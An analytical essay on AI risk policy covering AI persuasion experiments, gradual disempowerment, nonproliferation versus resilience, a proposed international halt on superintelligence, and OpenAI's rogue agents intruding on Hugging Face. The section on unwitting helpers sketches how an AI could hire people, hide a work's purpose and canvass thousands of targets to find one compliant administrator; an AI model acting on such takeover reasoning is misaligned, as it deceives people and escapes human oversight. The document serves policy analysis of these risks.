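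The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. The number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds, but their accuracy made little difference.

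This could partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since the AI wasn't more persuasive per word. But they had written that speed is irrelevant in most areas of human ability, and in typed persuasion speed explained the AI's whole advantage. A system trying to persuade people would have no reason to slow down.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus, and a canvasser or an AI tried to get them to give some of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by 21.3 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is much more certain than the reported ratio of more than three to one, which is unreliable because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

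None of this meets the terms of the prediction. People give up nothing when they change an opinion in a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed donations as well, when discussing an earlier study in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often give to charity willingly, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI could talk somebody into doing something dangerous. That objection applies even more strongly to a donation of £1.

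The prediction has therefore not been refuted, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. That reasoning assumed that human persuaders are already near the limit of what is possible, and in typed conversation, world champions with weeks of notice and a cash incentive were not. Narayanan and Kapoor would now have to argue that people's self-interest sets a separate limit on persuasion, which is plausible but untested. An experiment that harmed its participants would be unethical, so the evidence will probably have to come from records of fraud.

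### Helpers who don't know they are helping

The clause about self-interest also leaves out much of what a takeover plan would need. In Yudkowsky's sketch, somebody pays a person to mix the proteins, an odd but apparently harmless job that the person doesn't see as against their own interest. An AI with money could hire couriers, programmers and lawyers in the ordinary way. It would need persuasion mostly to hide what the work was for, and in these conversations people were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

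An average effect can also mislead here, because a politician has to move a large part of the electorate, whereas a conspirator may need only one system administrator out of thousands. An AI that can hold thousands of conversations at once can still succeed after many refusals, such as the one from the software maintainer who turned down malicious code, as long as nobody who refuses raises the alarm. If the request is plainly criminal, somebody probably would raise it.

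The effects of persuasion in these experiments also largely faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more of it than the others. These results fit a plan that needs people to act once within the hour much better than one that needs them to stay loyal for a year.

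The participants were also paid to stay in the conversation. An AI trying to influence a minister would first have to get past the minister's staff, and then compete with colleagues the minister has known for years. The experiments compared the AI only with strangers, so they didn't measure how it would do against a trusted friend. On this evidence, institutions protect people more by controlling who gets to talk to them than by making them harder to convince.

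### Handing over decisions because it pays

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future without any AI system plotting to take it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they couldn't work without people. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so rulers who ignore them risk strikes, unrest and desertion.

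If AI did most of this work more cheaply, organisations would need people less and have less reason to take account of them. Political scientists have noticed something similar in some countries that depend on oil revenue, where governments have little need to tax their citizens and so can listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses would reinforce each other. People with less economic power would have less influence over laws, and the laws would then do less to protect their economic position.

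Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it, without anyone being deceived. Suppose two insurers use the same AI to settle claims. One has staff review every decision, and the other has them review one in a hundred. If the AI is seldom wrong, the second insurer has lower costs and can charge less, so the first must cut back its reviews too or lose customers.

All the practical obstacles the critics describe apply to this story, but they have a different effect. In a takeover story, people's reluctance to adopt AI hinders the AI. Here adoption itself is the hazard, so slow adoption postpones the harm. The delay is useful because it gives people time to write rules and see how the early cases turn out. But unless somebody changed the incentives in the meantime, the insurers would still reach the same position, in thirty years instead of three.

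Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree about the incentives. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that if a human has to approve every AI decision, usually either that person starts approving decisions without properly checking them or the firm loses to a less careful rival. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI by other means, such as audits, and they expect the market to encourage this because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

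That argument holds while AI is unreliable, but it gets weaker as AI improves. An insurer has a reason to catch false claims because its system loses money by paying them, but if the system works perfectly, the insurer loses nothing by leaving customers with no one at the company to argue with. The company with the "2x" mandate cut back human review of code without obvious harm, which is how a market would reward less oversight.

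Understanding AI offers a different reason for calm, arguing that people can delegate tactics to AI and keep control of strategy. A self-driving taxi decides when to brake, for example, while the passenger chooses the destination. This division works for a taxi, but it is harder to maintain when the strategy depends on facts that only the AI has had time to read. A board that always accepts the AI's recommendation has little control over strategy, even though it still votes.

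The strongest objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that its argument requires AI to replace people almost completely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once a machine does a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. If this continues, firms and governments will still need people, and people will keep their leverage. Most firms have made only limited use of AI so far, which is consistent with this view. But some people could keep their leverage while others lose it. If an economy came to depend on a few thousand engineers, a strike by them would be very effective, but a strike by other workers would not.

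Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish this kind of loss from a sudden catastrophe and point out that delegation alone doesn't permanently disempower people. People may keep the right to take decisions back, along with alternatives to the AI and institutions able to make the change. A legal right may not be enough, though. If nobody trained new people, ordinary skills could be "uninvented", much as MacKenzie and Spinardi thought nuclear weapons could be. An insurer could still decide to stop using its AI after its last claims assessors had retired, but nobody there would know how to settle a claim.

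## Whether safety measures face the same obstacles

Anyone who thinks institutions will be slow to use AI should also expect them to be slow to protect themselves from it. Somebody has to pay for, approve and carry out many protective measures, often before any harm is visible. For example, an insurer that wanted to be able to settle claims without AI would have to keep training assessors it didn't currently need.

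Much of the debate about remedies is between supporters of nonproliferation, who would restrict access to powerful AI, and supporters of resilience, who would strengthen society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. Both approaches require institutions to act, but each fails in a different way.

### Thompson's case for extraordinary action

Thompson accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the economy. In his essay of May 6, 2026, he notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, growth was average and unemployment was still under 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. But he doubts that past technologies are a good guide to AI's dangers, writing that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses.

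Kapoor and Narayanan answered him two weeks later in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. As they report his argument, AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect, so the government needs "extraordinary" powers to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They complain that he never specifies these powers. In their own account, a measure is extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They hold that a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

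A presidential ban on a model, imposed under emergency powers because terrorists might misuse it, would be extraordinary in all three ways. Voluntary testing before release would be much less extraordinary. Kapoor and Narayanan think such tests could help if they gave defenders more time to prepare, and they consider American export controls on chips a modest measure too.

Their criteria are a sensible guide to how much a measure restricts liberty, but they don't measure the size of the danger. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when the harm is a database theft, because the victims can recover and lawmakers can write a better law next time, but it is much less reasonable when the harm is an engineered disease. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, so their disagreement with Thompson is partly about which AI risks resemble the database theft.

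### The case against nonproliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument against nonproliferation is that it faces practical obstacles of its own. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are widely known and rival states can match the best models within months.

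To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would therefore have to add more and more restrictions. It might begin with export controls, then ban open-weight models, then require a licence for each release. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who favour extraordinary measures to say where they would stop.

They also give examples of earlier restrictions that went too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalised putting any description of bomb-making on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

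These examples are a good warning against panic, but encryption is a favourable case for their argument because it mostly protects people. They themselves mention a less favourable case, dynamite, which terrorists widely used after its invention. The public accepted more government surveillance as a result.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation would also create new dangers. If only a few companies could build advanced models, many products would depend on the same models, and a single flaw would affect them all. Worms that targeted Microsoft Windows in the 2000s exploited this kind of uniformity. Only the companies' researchers would have the deep access needed for safety research. And if somebody stole a model, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would have few other defences.

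The argument about erosion is convincing, but restrictions that delay attackers by only a few months can still be valuable, depending on what defenders do in that time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this when they say restricted access might help in the short run. A six-month delay is worth a great deal if hospitals patch their software before it ends, and nearly worthless if they don't.

### Resilience and the competence it needs

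Kapoor and Narayanan propose mostly unglamorous resilience measures. For cybersecurity, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and rewards for people who report flaws in software that no technology company sells. For biology, they want better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, closer tracking of dangerous substances, and trusted experts who try to get past these controls and report the gaps. These measures would help whether an attacker got instructions from a library or a chatbot.

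They acknowledge that resilience is difficult because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they write that American state capacity has been "hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism". They suspect this is one reason people find extraordinary measures tempting, since a president can order a company to do something without waiting for everyone else.

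This is the Oakland problem again, and it complicates their earlier remark that there is little hope for radical policies if the easy ones fail. A radical policy can need fewer approvals than an easy one. An executive order restricting a model needs one signature, but protecting the country's hospitals needs action from thousands of managers, each with more urgent things to do.

But resilience, unlike the Oakland programme, doesn't need every part to work. Suppose a government tries to secure 1,000 hospitals and each attempt has a 90% chance of success. It has essentially no chance of securing all 1,000, but it can expect to secure about 900. Criminals may then concentrate on the other 100, but the country is still much better off.

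Resilience works less well when an attacker needs only one gap. If 90% of suppliers screened orders for dangerous genetic sequences, a terrorist could look for a supplier among the other 10%. Resilience therefore works better against ordinary hacking than against a biological attack, unless later defences, such as early detection of an outbreak, also work.

Some of the necessary measures have support from both sides. In their joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test systems during and after training, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection. They also wanted governments to hire people who understand AI and to watch for a company secretly using AI to make rapid progress. About six months later, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had found no concrete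 federal action on transparency or auditing requirements, though they did find a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber risks.

These writers' agreement doesn't mean Congress agreed, but the episode still counts against the hope that institutions will adopt sensible measures once experts stop quarrelling. It also makes Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument less reassuring, because they expect people to control AI largely through institutions that they themselves say often fail to act.

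Accidents sometimes overcome this inertia. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the Hugging Face intrusion with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that infected 10% of machines on the internet in 1988. The worm frightened industry and government into preparing for deliberate attacks. The think tank concludes that people should expect incidents like the intrusion, and even welcome them. That is reasonable if the accidents stay small and institutions learn from them, but OpenAI's staff didn't learn enough from several smaller warnings before July.

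Jackson (2026), writing for the policy institute RAND, makes a related case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He thinks damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies build agents into complex systems. If so, a country that handles incidents well could get more out of AI than one that merely adopts it faster, and governments would have an economic reason to prepare even if they doubted the catastrophic risks.

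### What a worldwide halt would require

Yudkowsky and Soares want something much more drastic. In The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky says he would call their book a success if it helped bring about an effective international treaty to shut AI down. He calls anything less "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

The most detailed plan comes from their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing systems.

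| Step | What the plan requires | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The US and China sign, then bring in nearly every other country | Neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 |
| Limits on training | A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and approval for runs above 10²² | Better methods get the same capability from fewer operations |
| Finding existing chips | Any group of more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000, goes to a monitored site | Each side suspects the other of hiding some |
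| Tracking new chips | Inspectors watch the few companies that can make them | Smuggling |
| Limits on research | Governments bar work towards superintelligence and check on the researchers who could do it | A major discovery could come with little warning |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, and stronger action if they fail | Secret projects and countries outside the agreement |

The limits on research are probably the most controversial part, but Scher and colleagues include them because the computing needed to reach a given level of capability is falling, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate they cite. The ban starts at 100 times the amount of computing at which monitoring starts. At that rate, a model right at the ban's threshold today could be trained below the monitored level in a little over four years. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations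 as the ban allows, so a developer could legally train an equally capable model in roughly 15 months.

A halt on training alone would therefore weaken over time, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect of any restriction. Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to restrict research as well as hardware. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so these people could be tracked through intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers. This is conceivable, but it is a clear example of the escalation Kapoor and Narayanan warn about. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

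The two sides also seem to disagree about whether AI has a physical bottleneck. On the book's website, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that so few companies can make advanced AI chips that stopping production would be simple. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no equivalent of uranium. Both can be largely right, because training a new frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors might find, while copying an existing open-weight model takes almost no resources. A chip-based treaty is therefore more promising for stopping somebody from creating superintelligence than for keeping today's hacking tools away from criminals.

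AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives some further support for the treaty. A ban doesn't necessarily push an industry abroad, because centres of innovation depend on capital, educated workers and the rule of law, and are hard to rebuild elsewhere. The article adds that a technology is much easier to copy once it exists, so the difficulty of relocating helps a ban most before anyone has built the technology.

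### How the book's authors answer the charge of impracticality

How well a halt works depends on which countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Neither estimate includes the time it would then take to reach superintelligence.

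*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, argues that no country would defect if it understood the threat, because its leaders don't want to die either. If a country pressed ahead anyway, it says, the others might have to use military force. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent, and says humanity has managed nuclear weapons fairly well for eighty years.

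This answer makes enforcement look easier by assuming that the leaders of every powerful country have been persuaded that building superintelligence would certainly kill them, but persuading them is harder than enforcement. The website concedes that a reckless country might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate an agreement. That risk might persuade a government to sign, but a government that sees a 90% chance of survival still has something to gain by cheating. The treaty would then have to rely on inspections and force, as ordinary arms control does.

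North Korea is also an odd example for the website to use. Other countries failed to stop it from building nuclear weapons, but its leaders haven't used them because they fear the consequences. If building superintelligence is itself the disaster, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, deterring its use would be too late. Their treaty would have to prevent anyone from building it, which is what nuclear nonproliferation failed to do with North Korea.

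A halt is harder to sustain the longer it has to last, and the one hoped for on the website would last about eighty years. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody secretly built superintelligence, a halt would have only a 45% chance of lasting that long. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 92%. Nobody knows the real figure, but the calculation shows how reliable enforcement would have to be. A five-year halt would have a 95% chance of lasting even at the higher rate. Scher and colleagues think a pause of that length might reduce the risk substantially, although it might not be enough.

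The writer Casey Mock says that people who predict AI doom treat politicians as "game pieces that will respond sensibly to carefully constructed arguments" and leave out bad faith, impulsiveness and petty rivalries. Gary Marcus, who supports stronger AI safety measures, quotes this criticism in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He adds that their warnings made AI sound so powerful that they enriched the companies and convinced the White House that it needed the technology.

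Mock's criticism fits the website's answer, which relies heavily on leaders following an argument to its conclusion, but it fits the detailed plan less well. Scher and colleagues say that the political will doesn't exist, and they expect governments to distrust each other and some to cheat. They propose starting with measures to build confidence and transparency and adding the more demanding parts later. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the website, describes its numerical limits as guesses and acknowledges that governments may prefer smaller steps at first. According to *Article V Chip Consolidation*, moving chips to declared sites would be an important early step because it would let inspectors see how the chips' owners use them.

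Marcus's claim that the warnings backfired is hard to test. AI companies had customers and investors of their own, and we can't observe what would have happened without the warnings. But the claim raises a difficulty for any campaign to warn about AI, because a government persuaded that AI is immensely powerful may decide to get it first.

### After the July intrusion

The months after the Hugging Face intrusion were a small test of how quickly institutions respond once a danger is no longer hypothetical. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that over a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a warning. In the same period, the Senate Commerce Committee postponed work on AI bills until after the summer recess.

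Other politicians were more energetic. Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch* describes a proposed way to shut down AI systems in an emergency. But a proposal is an early step, and a switch would help only if someone noticed the danger in time to use it.

OpenAI moved faster than Congress. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the company announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. A company can change its own procedures without outside approval, which is an advantage in an emergency. But it can also reverse those changes freely, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept its word.

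Competition gives companies a reason to go back on such promises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called on the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of its most advanced systems. A summary on Stratechery's *Hugging Face* page dismisses this as unrealistic and says it seems mostly aimed at political control of AI. Anthropic would benefit from some kinds of restriction, but whether rival companies could agree to slow down is a separate question.

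Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a mathematical model of two firms in a race that will ruin both unless they stop. When the firms trust each other moderately, they may stop immediately or race to ruin, and either choice makes sense for a firm that expects the other to do the same. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their work, as well as tools to verify that information.

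The model leaves out much, including investors, governments and the other firms in the race. Still, it suggests that a failure to slow down wouldn't prove that slowing down was impossible. The same companies with the same incentives might stop if they could check on each other. Transparency and auditing, which both *AI 2027* and its critics support, would therefore make a later agreement easier to reach as well as inform the public.

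### Repairs that arrive too late

Defenders can lose even when they already know how to protect themselves. In March 2017 Microsoft released an update that fixed a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, a worm called WannaCry spread through computers that still had the flaw and disrupted dozens of hospital trusts in England. Installing the update would have been enough to protect those computers.

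Scher and colleagues expect AI to cause this problem on a larger scale. They accept that people may eventually be able to protect all critical computer systems, but think AI will probably be able to attack them before defenders have finished. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies to be "at real risk", and say that programmes giving selected defenders early access to AI are important but insufficient.

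Once a suitable AI model exists, an organisation needs time to find and repair its flaws, and attackers need time to get an equally good model. This dangerous period lasts for however much longer the organisation takes.

AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, which gives a rough idea of the attackers' delay. The repair times below are invented, and the table assumes that defenders can use the new model from the first day.

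| Time the organisation needs for repairs | Exposed if attackers are 5 months behind | Exposed if restrictions double that to 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Not at all | Not at all |
| 8 months | 3 months | Not at all |
| 24 months | 19 months | 14 months |

Restricting the model helps the organisation in the middle row most, because it can finish its repairs with a little more time. The slowest organisation stays exposed for over a year either way, so it needs money and staff more than a longer delay. This is a reason to use restrictions and resilience together, since each makes the other more useful.

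The assumption about the first day is generous. A small hospital outside Anthropic's access programme for Mythos can't use the model to check its own systems, though it may benefit when technology companies in the programme repair software it buys. If the hospital has to wait for an open-weight model, it gets one at the same time as criminals do, and it is exposed for as long as its repairs take.

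The table also shows why slow adoption doesn't protect an organisation by itself. Suppose general inertia doubles both delays for the organisation in the middle row. Attackers now need 10 months instead of 5, but repairs take 16 months instead of 8, so the exposure doubles from 3 months to 6. If inertia instead adds the same number of months to both delays, the exposure starts later but still lasts 3 months.

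Obstacles reduce this kind of risk only when they slow the harmful use more than the defence. Screening orders for genetic material does this, because it delays a legitimate laboratory slightly and may stop an attacker altogether. Many of the obstacles in studies of AI adoption slow the defence more. A hospital may need a budget, a contract and a committee's approval before running a new security tool, while a criminal with a downloaded model needs none of these.
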